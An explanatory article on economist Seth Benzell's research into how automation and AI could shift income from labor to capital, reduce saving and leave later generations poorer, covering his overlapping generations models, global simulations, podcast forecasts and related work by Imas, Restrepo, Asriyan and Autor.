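# Seth Benzell on AI, human replacement, labor share and the welfare of future generations

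## Seth Benzell's work and the economics it uses

Seth Benzell is an economist at Chapman University in California who studies automation and its effects on income, saving and growth. Much of his research since 2015 is about who would earn the income if machines did the work, who would save part of it, and what would remain for people born later. These questions are connected because workers' retirement savings pay for many of the machines, buildings and software that the next generation will use. A technology that lowers wages can therefore, in principle, leave the next generation with less capital to work with, even while it raises output today.

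Benzell studied economics, physics and mathematics at Tulane University and received his doctorate in economics from Boston University in 2016, according to his Stanford Digital Economy Lab profile. His adviser was Laurence Kotlikoff, who since the early 1980s has built computer models of how taxes, pensions and ageing move resources between generations. After a postdoc at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Benzell moved in July 2020 to Chapman University, where he is an assistant professor of management science. He is also a fellow of the Stanford lab.

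Benzell hosts the podcast Justified Posteriors with Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Boston University. The podcast began in late 2024, as Krass reports in *Economics and AI Meet on ‘Justified Posteriors’ Podcast*. In a typical episode, the hosts state what they believe about a question, discuss a paper on it, and then say whether they have changed their minds. Benzell has made some of his most explicit forecasts about AI on the podcast, often with probabilities.

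### The works in order

Benzell's small theoretical models have a few equations and show the conditions under which an outcome can happen. His large simulations use population and budget data for most of the world to produce figures for particular regions and years under a given technology scenario. The podcast forecasts are his own judgement, not model output.

- 2015, with revisions up to 2018: *Robots Are Us*, with Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs. A small theoretical model of machines that replace workers.
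- April 2015: Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), *Robots: Curse or Blessing?* A still simpler theoretical model of the same problem.
- September 2021: Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2021), *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation*. A large simulation in which regions decide whether to automate.
- March 2024: Benzell and Ye (2024), *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*. A white paper that applies the large simulation to much faster automation.
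- 2025: *The Future of Global Economic Power*, with Kotlikoff and others. A large simulation of population and budgets. It reached print late: the 2021 paper already builds on it.
- October 2025: Benzell and Fradkin, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* A podcast episode with spoken forecasts.
- March 2026: Justified Posteriors' *Alex Imas*. A podcast conversation with a behavioral economist from the University of Chicago about whether AI could shrink an economy.
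- August 2026: Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*. The newest large simulation, on ageing and AI together.

The simulations are larger than the 2015 models and also represent automation differently. In *Robots: Curse or Blessing?* a robot produces goods with no worker present. In the simulations every production method uses some labor, and automation means that a region switches to a method in which more of the income goes to owners of capital and highly skilled workers. A result from one kind of model therefore does not automatically confirm a result from the other.

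### Labor share, and what machines do to it

The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which means machines, buildings, software, and the firms that hold them. Benzell and Fradkin put today's labor share at about 60 percent.

Workers' total pay can rise even as the labor share falls. If workers receive 60 percent of an income of 100, they get 60. If automation doubles income to 200 and cuts their share to 40 percent, they get 80. With a 40 percent share, income has to grow by half, to 150, for total pay to stay at 60. If it grows by less, total pay falls. This is why Benzell forecasts the labor share and wages separately, and why he can expect the labor share to fall a long way while thinking wages are more likely than not to rise.

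The labor share also doesn't measure who owns the capital. A bus driver with a pension fund earns both wages and capital income, and a country where everyone owned an equal part of the robots could have a labor share near zero without anyone going hungry.

Whether a new machine helps or hurts a worker depends partly on whether the two are complements or substitutes. Two inputs are complements if more of one raises demand for the other, as more trucks raise demand for drivers. They are substitutes if more of one lowers demand for the other, as self-driving trucks would lower demand for drivers. Benzell's examples are peanut butter and jelly for complements, and butter and margarine for substitutes.

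Benzell qualifies the second case with a story about a whaler whose friend invents the oil well and ends up with a hundred times as much oil. If oil is the only thing anyone consumes, the whaler has as much as before and is no worse off. If people want other goods too, the new oil drives down the price of oil relative to those goods, and the whaler is ruined. So a machine that does exactly what a person does may or may not lower that person's income, depending on what else people buy and whether the machine uses up something the worker needs. In Benzell's work, the most important such resource is investment. He says on the podcast that someone who builds a robot may not be building a computer for a human to use.

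### Where capital comes from

Somebody has to pay for a machine before it produces anything, and the money comes from income that people saved. For the world as a whole, this year's saving is next year's addition to the capital stock. A single country can invest more than it saves by borrowing other countries' savings, so the large simulations let capital cross borders.

Saving matters even more if machines can do everything. Output then depends only on how many machines there are and how good they are, which economists call an AK model (A for productivity, K for capital). If each dollar of robots yields 25 cents of output a year and robots don't wear out, a society that saves 20 percent of its output adds 5 percent to its robots each year and grows by 5 percent. One that saves 40 percent grows by 10 percent. This is the reasoning behind the line on Benzell's profile at the Stanford Digital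 Economy Lab that in such a world "the most important growth policy is national savings policy."

How much a country saves depends on who receives its income, because people differ in their marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra dollar that a person spends rather than saves. If a 35-year-old worker spends 60 cents of an extra dollar and a retiree spends 90, moving $100 from the worker to the retiree lowers national saving by $30, even though total income and both people's spending habits are unchanged.

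It is disputed whether workers or owners of capital save more of any extra income. Imas, in his conversation with Benzell on Justified Posteriors, cited research in which rich owners of capital spend a smaller share of extra income than workers do, which suggests that a shift of income from labor to capital would raise saving. Benzell answered that this compares different people at one moment, whereas his models follow the same people through life, as they save for retirement while working and spend the money afterwards. Fradkin objected that many wealthy old people spend very little and pass their fortunes on. Benzell granted that some treat wealth as a family asset, but replied that most dynasties also spend it, only over several generations. His concession matters because a fortune that takes a century to spend can pay for a lot of machines in the meantime, and the bigger such fortunes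 are, the less a shift of income toward owners has to reduce saving.

### Overlapping generations

An overlapping generations model has young workers and older owners of savings living side by side, with a new generation following each one. Sachs and colleagues use the barest version, in which a life has two periods, youth and old age, each of them decades long. One round goes like this:

1. The young work and earn a wage, w. They spend a fixed fraction of it, φ, and save the rest, (1 − φ)w.
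2. Their savings buy capital for the next period. They can choose machines that need workers or robots that do not, and they pick whichever will pay more.
3. In the next period they are old and no longer work. They collect their savings with the return, spend all of it, and die without leaving anything to their children.
4. A new generation of young people meets the capital that the old own. What these workers earn depends on how much of that capital makes labor more productive, and what they can save depends on what they earn.

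Since the model also assumes that capital wears out completely within a period, the next period's capital stock equals (1 − φ) times this period's wages. If φ is 0.6 and wages are 100, the next generation starts with capital of 40. If wages drop to 80, it starts with 32.

That formula leaves out the interest rate, which affects saving in two opposing ways. A higher return makes each saved dollar worth more in old age, which is a reason to save more. It also means that a person needs to save fewer dollars for the same retirement, which is a reason to save less. The two effects cancel exactly because Sachs and colleagues measure well-being with logarithms. This is a convenient assumption more than an established fact about people, but it makes the mechanism easy to see, because saving then depends only on the pay of the young.

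Many other models of growth assume a single family that lives forever. This family earns all the wages and owns all the capital, so shifting a dollar from labor income to capital income leaves its total income unchanged. Say the family is willing to postpone spending whenever capital pays more than 4 percent a year. If a wave of new machines makes capital scarce and pushes the return up to 8 percent, the family spends less and invests more until capital is plentiful enough to bring the return back to 4 percent. Sachs and colleagues therefore expect a change in the labor share to have no major effect in this kind of model.

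In the two-period model, the same 8 percent leads to no extra saving, because the old will not live to benefit from it and the young can save only from their wages. Real economies have both kinds of saver. Benzell told Imas that one patient institution with a large enough fortune, such as the Harvard endowment, would keep reinvesting at high interest rates and could eventually end a shortage of capital. How well the overlapping generations model describes the world therefore depends a good deal on how much wealth such patient savers hold.

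The large simulations keep the pattern that Benzell and colleagues call "young savers and old spenders", but also model the ages in between. Their 2026 model has people of every age from 0 to 100 in 17 regions and three skill groups. They grow up, work, retire on a pension and may die in any year. Some leave money behind, but only because they died sooner than they had planned for. The model finds wages and interest rates that make everyone's plans compatible in every year, which takes more than three million equations.

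When the population ages in such a model, there are more retirees with savings for each worker. That means more capital per worker, which raises wages and lowers returns on capital. But if the government taxes the young heavily to pay for pensions, they have less left to save, and the increase in capital per worker can shrink or even reverse.

### Output, wages, labor share and lifetime welfare

In Benzell's results, these four measures often move in different directions. Output is everything an economy produces in a year. Wages are what workers earn after adjusting for prices, and an average can hide a gap between skilled and unskilled workers. The labor share is the fraction of total income paid to workers.

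Lifetime welfare measures how well off people born in a given year are over their whole lives. In the two-period model, it equals φ times the logarithm of their consumption when young plus (1 − φ) times the logarithm of their consumption when old. The large simulations also include leisure, so a person who earns the same in fewer hours is better off.

An invented economy with one young and one old person shows how the measures can diverge. The young person spends half the wage and saves half, and the old person spends all the capital income. The welfare column gives the square root of the product of the two amounts spent, which ranks lives in the same order as the logarithms do when φ is one half.

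| Economy | Output | Labor share | Wage | Spending when young | Spending when old | Lifetime welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 60 | 30 | 40 | 34.6 |
| Output doubles | 200 | 40% | 80 | 40 | 120 | 69.3 |
| Output rises by a fifth | 120 | 40% | 48 | 24 | 72 | 41.6 |
| Output rises by a tenth | 110 | 20% | 22 | 11 | 88 | 31.1 |

Output is higher and the labor share is lower in all three automated economies. When output rises by a fifth, the wage falls from 60 to 48, but lifetime welfare still rises because people's savings earn much more. In the last row, the wage falls to 11. A comfortable old age does not make up for such a low wage in youth, so lifetime welfare ends up below its starting point even though output is higher.

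Each row describes an economy that has settled down, with every generation living the same life as the one before. But people who are already near retirement when the machines arrive can end up better off than both their parents and their children, because they saved out of the old, higher wage and earn the new, higher return.

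## How better machines can leave later generations poorer

Benzell's argument that automation can hurt people born later has four premises:

1. Machines take over work that people used to do, which lowers the demand for labor.
2. Income therefore moves from young workers, who save for retirement, to older owners of capital, who spend.
3. Bequests and patient savers do not make up for the lost saving.
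4. The loss of saving outweighs the gain in productivity.

If all four hold, later generations start with less capital, earn less and have lower lifetime welfare than they would have had with the old technology. Economists call this immiserating growth.

Benzell takes his picture of such a society from Isaac Asimov's 1954 novel *The Caves of Steel*. As he described it to Imas on Justified Posteriors, most people in the novel live on public support in a kind of giant underground mall, and they riot when a robot threatens a job in a shoe shop. The society has one robot for every hundred people and could have a hundred robots for every person, but its people are too impatient to save up and build them.

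Better machines cannot leave later generations poorer in a growth model where people always save the same share of their income. Benzell objected to that assumption when The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked him to review a chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Benzell (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, rated the chapter 80 out of 100. His full report, on The Unjournal's page for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, praises the chapter's treatment of bottlenecks but criticizes the constant saving rate, which he thought fitted neither the model of a family that lives forever nor the overlapping generations model. He admitted to being "a bit of a partisan" on the issue because his own models depend on it.

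### Corn, prayer and code

Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, describe an economy with two goods. Corn stands for everything that machines can make, and prayer for services that only people can provide, such as therapy or coaching. Producing corn takes capital and code, which means software and all the other rules and instructions that help turn inputs into output. High-tech workers can write code or provide prayer, and they choose whichever pays more. Low-tech workers can only provide prayer. Code builds up like this:

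A(t) = δA(t−1) + zH(t)

A(t) is the stock of code in period t, H(t) is the number of coders, z is how much code each coder writes, and δ is the share of the previous period's code that is still useful. A period lasts 30 to 40 years. If δ is 0, every generation has to write all its code from scratch, and the stock is zH. If δ is 0.7, the stock settles at zH/(1 − 0.7), so the same number of coders sustains 3.3 times as much code. A δ of 0.7 means a company replaces about 1 percent of its code each year.

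In the model, a permanent rise in δ, the share of code that lasts into the next period, from 0 to 0.7 causes a boom at first. Coders used to earn only what firms paid to use their code for one period, but now they can also sell the right to use it later. High-tech workers leave prayer to write code, so prayer becomes scarcer and more expensive, and the people who still provide it can earn more too.

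Then the old code piles up. It does the same job as new code, so each addition is worth less, and eventually firms need coders mainly for maintenance. The paper's example is Junior, the world computer chess champion of 2013. Once a program beats every human, nobody needs to pay a programmer for a better way to beat humans. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, describes this as coders competing with dead coders. The living coders all find work by going back to selling prayer, but they earn less because its price drops as they arrive.

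Because their pay is lower, the young save less, and the next generation has less capital. Code is worth less when there is less capital to run it on, so coders' pay falls further. The young also use some of their remaining savings to buy old code from retirees, which builds no new machines.

The size of this effect depends on how much of their income the young save. The table shows changes from the starting point in two simulations that differ only in this saving rate.

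| | Saving 20%: peak | Saving 20%: long run | Saving 85%: peak | Saving 85%: long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income | +7.8% | −4.2% | +25.6% | +16.8% |
| Wages | +7.6% | −24.8% | +20.5% | −2.2% |
| Capital | falls at once | −65% | +8.7% | −35.8% |

When people save 20 percent, those who are young at the time of the breakthrough gain 14.2 percent in lifetime welfare, while those born in the long run lose 16.5 percent. The labor share rises from 75.0 to 75.7 percent, then falls to 57.5 percent. The economy ends up with about 50 percent more code than it started with, and fewer than half the original number of coders can maintain it. The wage figure accounts for the lower price of prayer. Measured in corn, the only good that people can invest, wages fall by almost half, which helps explain why so much capital disappears.

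When people save 85 percent, later generations are better off despite slightly lower wages, because they have large savings and the interest rate is 78 percent higher. No real population saves that much of its pay. Benzell and colleagues also ran simulations in which people save half their income and δ rises only to 0.5. If high-tech and low-tech workers are interchangeable in providing prayer, later generations gain 3.6 percent. If they complement each other, high-tech workers lose 1.0 percent and low-tech workers gain 18.8 percent.

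The harm also depends on other assumptions, including the rules on who may own and copy code. If capital and code are perfect substitutes, extra code does not reduce the value of new code, and the harm disappears. An invention that raises z, making living coders more productive, benefits everyone. But if people start spending more of their money on corn just as code becomes more durable, national income can fall by 30.3 percent in the long run, even though the young save 70 percent of their income.

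### Whether the data fit

In the 2018 revision, Benzell and colleagues compared their results with American data. The labor share fell by between 4.9 and 6.0 percentage points from 1975 to 2014, depending on how one splits the income of the self-employed. Intangible assets, which include code, rose from 17 percent of the market value of S&P 500 firms in 1975 to 84 percent in 2015. Both changes fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Benzell and colleagues cite economists who attribute the fall in the labor share to the accumulation of ordinary capital or to rising property values.

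A shortage of capital would be stronger evidence for the argument, but the data support it less well. Capital per worker grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year after 1985, although it had been shrinking by 0.5 percent a year since 2011. Real interest rates have fallen since the mid-1980s, whereas scarce capital should push them up. The authors call this a riddle and suggest that some other input, which is hard to expand, has become the bottleneck and now earns the income that capital would have earned. In his evaluation for The Unjournal, Benzell pointed to demographic change and a global savings surplus, and cited a simulation in which even automation at five times its historical rate did not raise interest rates. Either explanation could be right. But if other forces have kept capital plentiful, any effect of the process described in *Robots Are Us* has been outweighed.

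### Robots that compete with workers' tools

Sachs and colleagues leave code out of the model in *Robots: Curse or Blessing?* and divide capital into machines, which need workers, and robots, which do not. In the simplest version, both make the same good. When robots become more productive, investors move money out of machines until the remaining machines earn as much as robots do. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall.

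Replacement alone would not make later generations poorer. If workers needed no machines, a robot that did exactly their job would leave their wage unchanged and raise the return on their savings, so every generation would gain.

When workers do need machines, better robots give later generations a lower wage when young and a higher return when old. The wage matters more for welfare if

ε/(1 − ε) > s

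where ε is the share of income that machines earn in production with workers, and s is the share of wages that the young save. If machines earn a third, the left side is one half, and later generations lose whenever the young save less than half their wages. That is hardly an exotic condition.

Suppose that a worker with K machines produces K^(1/3), a robot produces θ, capital lasts one period and the young save 40 percent of their wages. Lifetime welfare is ln(wage) + 0.4 ln(return). The last column converts the change in welfare into an equal percentage change in spending throughout life.

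| Generation | Wage | Return on savings | Output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without robots | 0.344 | 1.25 | 0.516 | starting point |
| θ = 1.5, young just before the robots | 0.344 | 1.5 | 0.521 in old age | +7.6% |
| θ = 1.5, later generations | 0.314 | 1.5 | 0.503 | −1.8% |
| θ = 10, young just before the robots | 0.344 | 10 | 1.499 in old age | +130% |
| θ = 10, later generations | 0.122 | 10 | 0.609 | −19% |

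The first case is θ = 1.5. The last generation to earn the old wage saves 0.138. Investors put 0.105 of this into machines and 0.033 into robots, and output rises. But the next generation earns only 0.314 and saves 0.126. Investors still put 0.105 into machines, which leaves 0.021 for robots, and output settles below its starting level.

With θ = 10, output settles 18 percent above its original level, yet later generations are much worse off than with θ = 1.5. Each retiree earns a very high return, but on very small savings. The fourth premise is therefore stronger than an argument about welfare needs, because people can be worse off even when the productivity gain outweighs the loss of saving, if wages fall far enough.

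### When large innovations help

In the illustration, better robots always make later generations worse off, because people have nothing to sell that robots cannot make. Sachs and colleagues also consider an economy with a second good, such as personal services, that only people can produce, which makes harm less likely. In the example above, if services need no machines and people spend half their money on them, later generations lose when the saving rate is below 25 percent, instead of 50 percent. Harm becomes more likely the more readily people accept robot-made goods in place of human services.

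In a model with two goods, welfare can follow what the authors call a "noisy U" as robots improve. They simulate four improvements, five periods apart. After each of the first two, one generation of retirees does well and later generations end up worse off than before. With the third, robots take over all production of the good they can make. Workers crowd into services, wages and saving fall, and soon capital is so scarce that employing people alongside machines becomes profitable again. Wages recover, then saving, and robots take over again. How well people live then depends on which part of the cycle they are born in.

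The fourth improvement ends the cycle. Richer retirees want more services, which only people can supply, so the price of services rises and wages rise with it. The young save more, their savings buy more robots, and the economy keeps growing. In the paper's first simulation, where the young save 30 percent, raising the return on robots from 1.25 to 2 makes later generations worse off. The paper's formula implies that, with the same saving rate and tastes, lasting growth begins at a return of about 7.6. That is about 6 percent a year over 35 years, which is high but conceivable.

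### How much saving would prevent the harm

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas accepts the logic of *Robots Are Us* but doubts that the conditions will all occur together. On the podcast he compared the result to Goldilocks because it changes if people save a little more or a little less. Benzell agreed that many conditions must hold at once. Robots must be productive enough to draw investment away from workers, but not so productive that the gain outweighs the loss of saving.

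The published simulations support this only in part, because more saving prevents the harm but less saving makes it worse. They better support Imas's point about how many conditions the harm requires. With δ at 0.5 and saving at 10 percent, high-tech workers lose 22.4 percent in the long run, but low-tech workers gain 0.8 percent if the two groups complement each other. For everyone to lose, the two groups have to be close to interchangeable or some other assumption has to change. Imas was also asking whether total output would fall, which is a harder test than whether later generations would be worse off, and he says that welfare can fall while the economy grows.

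Imas has his own model in which AI shrinks the economy, but the cause is too much saving, whereas in Benzell's model people save too little and interest rates soar. Imas assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners of capital only 20 cents, because owners already have most of what they want. In his example, AI cuts the labor share from 60 to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. Output falls by almost 48 percent because firms cannot sell all they can make, and interest rates cannot fall far enough to turn all the saving into investment. Benzell told Imas that he would bet on too little saving, since people who expect to be richer tend to save less.

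Imas thinks policy would probably prevent both problems. Central banks and governments can support demand. Pension funds and governments would also have time to respond to a shortage of capital, because a period in *Robots Are Us* lasts 30 to 40 years.

Fradkin expects part of the response to come from culture. Groups with many children are a growing share of the population, and he thinks groups that save could grow in the same way, perhaps through a religious or rationalist movement for thrift. Benzell concedes the point, citing the Harvard endowment, which would keep reinvesting, and calls his result "unstable" if a large enough group saves at a high rate.

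How quickly this would help depends on the return. In the illustration with θ = 1.5, a group that owned 1 percent of all capital and reinvested everything would need more than eleven generations to own as much as everyone else together. With θ = 10, it would need about two. Even then, the group's fortune might not raise wages. Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda (2018) point out in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* that once robots are in use, wages in that model no longer depend on the amount of capital, and all extra savings go into robots. Output would recover, but workers would still earn 0.314. In *Robots Are Us*, by contrast, more capital makes code more valuable and so raises coders' pay. Benzell's concession therefore weakens *Robots Are Us* more than it weakens the simpler model.

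Kotlikoff defends the third premise more firmly than Benzell does. He says there is hardly any evidence in rich Western countries that people generally care for the next generation as economists' long-lived families do, and he points to the public debts and environmental damage that older people leave behind. *Robots Are Us* also cites several studies from the 1990s, most of them co-authored by Kotlikoff, that tested whether relatives share resources and found strong evidence against it. This evidence is a good reason to doubt that parents would deliberately compensate their children for lower wages, but it is a weaker reply to Fradkin's point about rich people who, whatever their motives, die with most of their money unspent. Kotlikoff answers that the heirs would spend it over time, possibly after the owners had moved it abroad.

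Kotlikoff also challenges Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's more optimistic model of automation, in which people keep inventing new tasks for themselves and households pass their gains on to their descendants. He thinks AI can already do some of the inventing. He says journals repeatedly rejected *Robots Are Us* as too conjectural.

### Harm through lost junior jobs

Later generations could also lose without any fall in saving. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, study careers where people must do junior work before senior work. If AI or robots do the junior work slightly more cheaply, junior pay falls. Senior pay rises by the same amount, because senior workers have cheaper help. A career that paid 40 and then 80 might now pay 35 and then 85. The total is the same, but more of it comes later, and people value money less the longer they wait for it. So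 some choose a job with no career ladder, which leaves the economy with fewer experienced workers and less output.

As with the noisy U, small improvements in automation cause harm, but large ones help because the direct gain from lower costs outweighs the loss of experience. Automating senior work has the opposite effect, because it raises junior pay and draws people into these careers.

Asriyan and colleagues have more direct evidence for their mechanism than Benzell and colleagues have for theirs. In American industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce became older on average, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. In their model, fitted to the American economy of 1980, realistic cost savings from robots still raised total output, but people leaving the labor force offset almost all the growth in GDP.

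They also prove that the transition is Pareto efficient, which means that no policy can help the losers without hurting somebody else. Workers who are senior when automation arrives get the higher senior pay without having taken the lower junior pay, and any policy that prevents the fall in output takes something from at least some workers. This is consistent with Sachs and colleagues, who show that transfers from old to young can leave every generation better off than if robots had never improved. The generation that receives the windfall would have to give up part of it, but would still be richer than without the improvement.

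## Labor share, wages and welfare in his simulations and forecasts

A falling labor share, falling wages and falling welfare are separate claims. The labor share falls in all of Benzell's main automation scenarios, but his results for wages and welfare differ a good deal across his works.

| Work | Labor share | Wages | Lifetime welfare of later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robots Are Us*, young save 20% | falls | fall by a quarter | falls |
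| 2021 simulation, automation at its past pace | falls slightly | fall for the low-skilled, rise for the high-skilled | falls for the average American |
| 2024 simulation, ten times that pace | falls by 26 points | by 2060, low-skilled Americans earn $10,000 a year more than in 2022, high-skilled $350,000 more | rises for Americans of all skill levels |
| 2024 simulation, ten times the pace and strong skill bias | falls sharply | fall for the low-skilled | falls for low-skilled Americans born before 2060 |
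| 2025 forecast for a century after human-level AI | very probably falls a long way | probably rise | no forecast |

### A world of 17 regions

In *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation*, Benzell and colleagues divide almost the whole world economy into 17 regions. They define the skill groups so that each earned a third of its region's labor income in 2017. About 5 percent of the world's adults are high-skilled and 75 percent low-skilled. In the model, people keep their parents' skill level for life.

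The model calculates a region's output by multiplying capital and the three kinds of labor, each raised to a power. In this formula, called a Cobb-Douglas function, each input's power equals its share of income. In the United States in 2017, the power is 0.341 for capital and 0.22 for each skill group. A new technology then becomes available each year. By 2050, the American powers are 0.369 for capital, 0.264 for high-skilled labor, 0.205 for middle-skilled and 0.161 for low-skilled, continuing the trend from 1980 to 2017.

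Firms adopt the new technology only if it lets them produce more. Suppose there is one kind of labor and each worker has k units of capital, so that output per worker is k^α. A technology that raises α from 0.34 to 0.60 increases output by about a fifth if k is 2, but reduces it by about a sixth if k is one half. Regions with plenty of capital per worker therefore automate first. The United States, Western Europe and Japan begin automating immediately, China begins in 2027, and India never automates.

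By 2050, simulated output is 5.1 percent higher in the United States and almost 13 percent higher in Western Europe than it would have been if automation had stopped in 2017. World output is 3.4 percent higher. Some regions lose because investors move their money to places that automate. Mexico has 9.2 percent less capital and produces 3.6 percent less. Interest rates fall from 6.0 percent in 2017 to 3.2 percent in 2050, only slightly above the 2.8 percent they would reach without automation. Ageing populations and high saving in China and India keep capital plentiful.

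The American labor share falls only from 65.9 to 63.1 percent. Because output is higher, workers' total pay is about the same as without automation, but in 2050 low-skilled workers earn 22.9 percent less and high-skilled workers 28.8 percent more. The paper's introduction presents nearly identical figures as changes since 2017, while its results section presents them as differences from a world without automation. The results section must be right, because a fall in the low-skilled share from 22 to 16.1 percent of a slightly larger output means about 23 percent less pay. Low-skilled wages could therefore still be higher in 2050 than today.

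Low-skilled Americans born in 2020 lose 12.8 percent in lifetime welfare, and high-skilled ones gain 24.2 percent. Since there are many more low-skilled people, the average American born that year loses 8 percent. Worldwide, 71.5 percent of workers in 2050 are worse off.

This simulation also leaves many later-born people worse off. Most of the American losses come from automation's skill bias. When Benzell and his co-authors let automation reduce the income shares of all three skill groups equally, low-skilled Americans born between 1990 and 2050 gain 0.8 to 4.3 percent, and the other two groups gain 2 to 7 percent. They call the effect of lost saving "relatively unimportant" here, and the world accumulates more capital with automation than without it.

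### Automation at ten times the pace

The 2021 paper also includes a run with automation at ten times its past pace and no skill bias. In this run, American output in 2050 is 115.3 percent higher than without automation, and the average American born in 2020 gains 42 percent in lifetime welfare.

Benzell and Ye developed this scenario in their March 2024 white paper, *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*. Capital's share of American income rises from about 34 percent to 60 percent by 2060. American output in 2050 is 71 percent above a baseline with ordinary automation according to the executive summary, but 75 percent above it according to the results and conclusion. Both figures are well below the 115 percent in the earlier paper, and the different baselines explain only part of that gap, so these figures are best read as rough magnitudes.

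World output in 2050 is almost unchanged, because much of the American boom depends on capital that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The simulations use an estimate from French factories that output rises by 0.3 percent for each percentage point added to capital's share, with the amounts of capital and labor held fixed. By that estimate, raising capital's share by 26 points would add only about 8 percent to output. The rest of the American gain has to come mainly from additional capital, which is scarce worldwide. People expect to be richer later, so they spend more now, and global capital grows more slowly than in the baseline until mid-century. China cannot profitably adopt the new technology until 2046.

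In the model, low-skilled Americans born in 2020 gain 49 percent in lifetime welfare, and high-skilled ones gain 70 percent. These gains differ much less than the changes in pay do. Higher returns on savings can make up part of the difference, as can public benefits, which governments raise in line with national income.

Later generations of Americans gain here, unlike in the small models, partly because workers remain useful. In a Cobb-Douglas model, more capital always raises wages, whereas in *Robots: Curse or Blessing?* it stops doing so once robots are in use. When the labor share falls from 66 to 40 percent, output must rise 65 percent to keep total pay the same. American output is more than 65 percent above the baseline by 2050 and 117 percent above it by 2080.

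American firms can also use other countries' savings, so lower pay for young Americans doesn't necessarily leave the next generation short of capital. There is still a capital shortage, but it mostly hurts countries that have not adopted the new technology. Workers there are in a similar position to workers in the small models, who lose investment to robots.

The simulation leaves out the case the small models were built to study, in which machines produce goods without any workers, so it doesn't refute them. Benzell and Ye wanted to try capital shares of 90 percent or more. They found that so much capital would leave Mexico and Sub-Saharan Africa that governments there could not pay for the welfare benefits the model assumes.

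### Scarce architects

With strong skill bias, the results for low-skilled Americans reverse. The share of national income going to the lowest-earning 76 percent of Americans falls from 22 to 4 percent by 2060. All low-skilled people born before 2060 lose, as do middle-skilled people born before 2035. The boost to American output is half as large, because there are too few highly skilled workers to fully use the technology.

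The reasoning behind this scenario comes from *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks* (Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques, 2021), retitled *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* in January 2022. Its model has a third input besides capital and ordinary labor, one that software can't copy and whose supply hardly grows. This input might be the work of exceptional people who know how to build a business around new technology, or an asset such as a dominant online platform.

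Suppose ordinary inputs (workers and machines together) and architects each earn half of an output of 100. Technology then doubles what the ordinary inputs can do, but the number of architects stays the same. If the two complement each other fairly strongly (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), output rises to 133. Architects earn two thirds of it, or 89. Workers and owners of ordinary capital share the remaining 44, down from 50.

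This could explain why interest rates fell while the labor share was also falling, a question *Robots Are Us* left open. Benzell and colleagues estimate the third input's income by adding the pay of the top 3 percent of earners to profits beyond the normal return on capital. In American non-financial companies, this total rose from 6.7 percent of value added in 1984 to 31.4 percent in 2006.

The estimate is weak evidence for scarce talent, since companies that face little competition also make high profits, and the authors acknowledge that the two explanations would look alike in the data. They also assume that people always save the same share of their income, an assumption Benzell criticized in his review for The Unjournal. The paper makes strong skill bias plausible but does not show whether AI will have that effect, and an AI that could do the architects' work would remove the bottleneck.

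### Forecasts for a century after human-level AI

In October 2025, Benzell and Fradkin discussed *We Won't Be Missed*, a paper by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who had been on Benzell's dissertation committee. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI and robots that can do any economically valuable work.

As the hosts describe it, Restrepo's model distinguishes bottleneck work from accessory work. The economy needs ever more bottleneck work, such as producing computing power, to keep growing, but it can grow without accessory work, such as live music. Machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some accessory work because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. The labor share approaches zero, but wages don't fall below their pre-AGI level, because people could always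 ignore the machines and trade with one another as they did before.

Benzell made these forecasts for a century after AGI, assuming that humanity survives:

- There is a more than 90 percent chance that the labor share falls very far, to perhaps 5, 10 or 20 percent.
- There is a less than 10 percent chance that it falls below 1 percent.
- There is a 70 percent chance that the average real wage worldwide is higher than today. Fradkin said 80 percent.

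After the discussion, Benzell lowered the last figure to 69 percent. The episode's written notes say 71.

If the labor share fell from 60 to 10 percent over a century, income per person would have to grow 1.8 percent a year to keep average pay steady. If the share fell to 1 percent over the same period, the required growth would be 4.2 percent a year.

Benzell expects some paid work to remain because people will insist that a human do it. His example is a Jewish ceremony in which parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Fradkin thought a virtual priest could collect the money, but Benzell replied that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted.

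Benzell objects mainly to Restrepo's claim that wages have a floor, because people can go back to the old economy only if they still have the tools and materials it needs. Benzell pointed out that machines might use up the wood in the forest before people could make anything from it. More importantly, Restrepo leaves out the possibility that investment in AI replaces investment that would have made people more productive. Wages could then fall because nobody pays for workers' equipment or training. Benzell suggested that AI may already be reducing investment in the skills of some young people.

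The objection is good, and the 2021 simulation contains a mild version of it, in which Mexican workers lose capital to countries that automate. But the objection is about wages, and as Fradkin noted, people who owned the machines could do without wages.

### Can a lower labor share raise wages?

David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, and the independent researcher B.N. Kausik go further than Benzell and argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) that a fall in the labor share can itself raise wages. The average wage equals the labor share times output per hour, so automation that lowers the labor share raises the wage if it increases output per hour by a larger proportion. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work.

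In a simple Cobb-Douglas case, the wage is λk^(1−λ), where λ is the labor share and k is capital per hour of work. The wage is highest when λ = 1/ln k, so with $250 of capital per hour, the best labor share for workers would be about 18 percent. Autor and Kausik estimate a slightly more general version for the United States and 11 other industrialized countries and conclude that the labor share is too high in all of them. They attribute about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the decline in the labor share.

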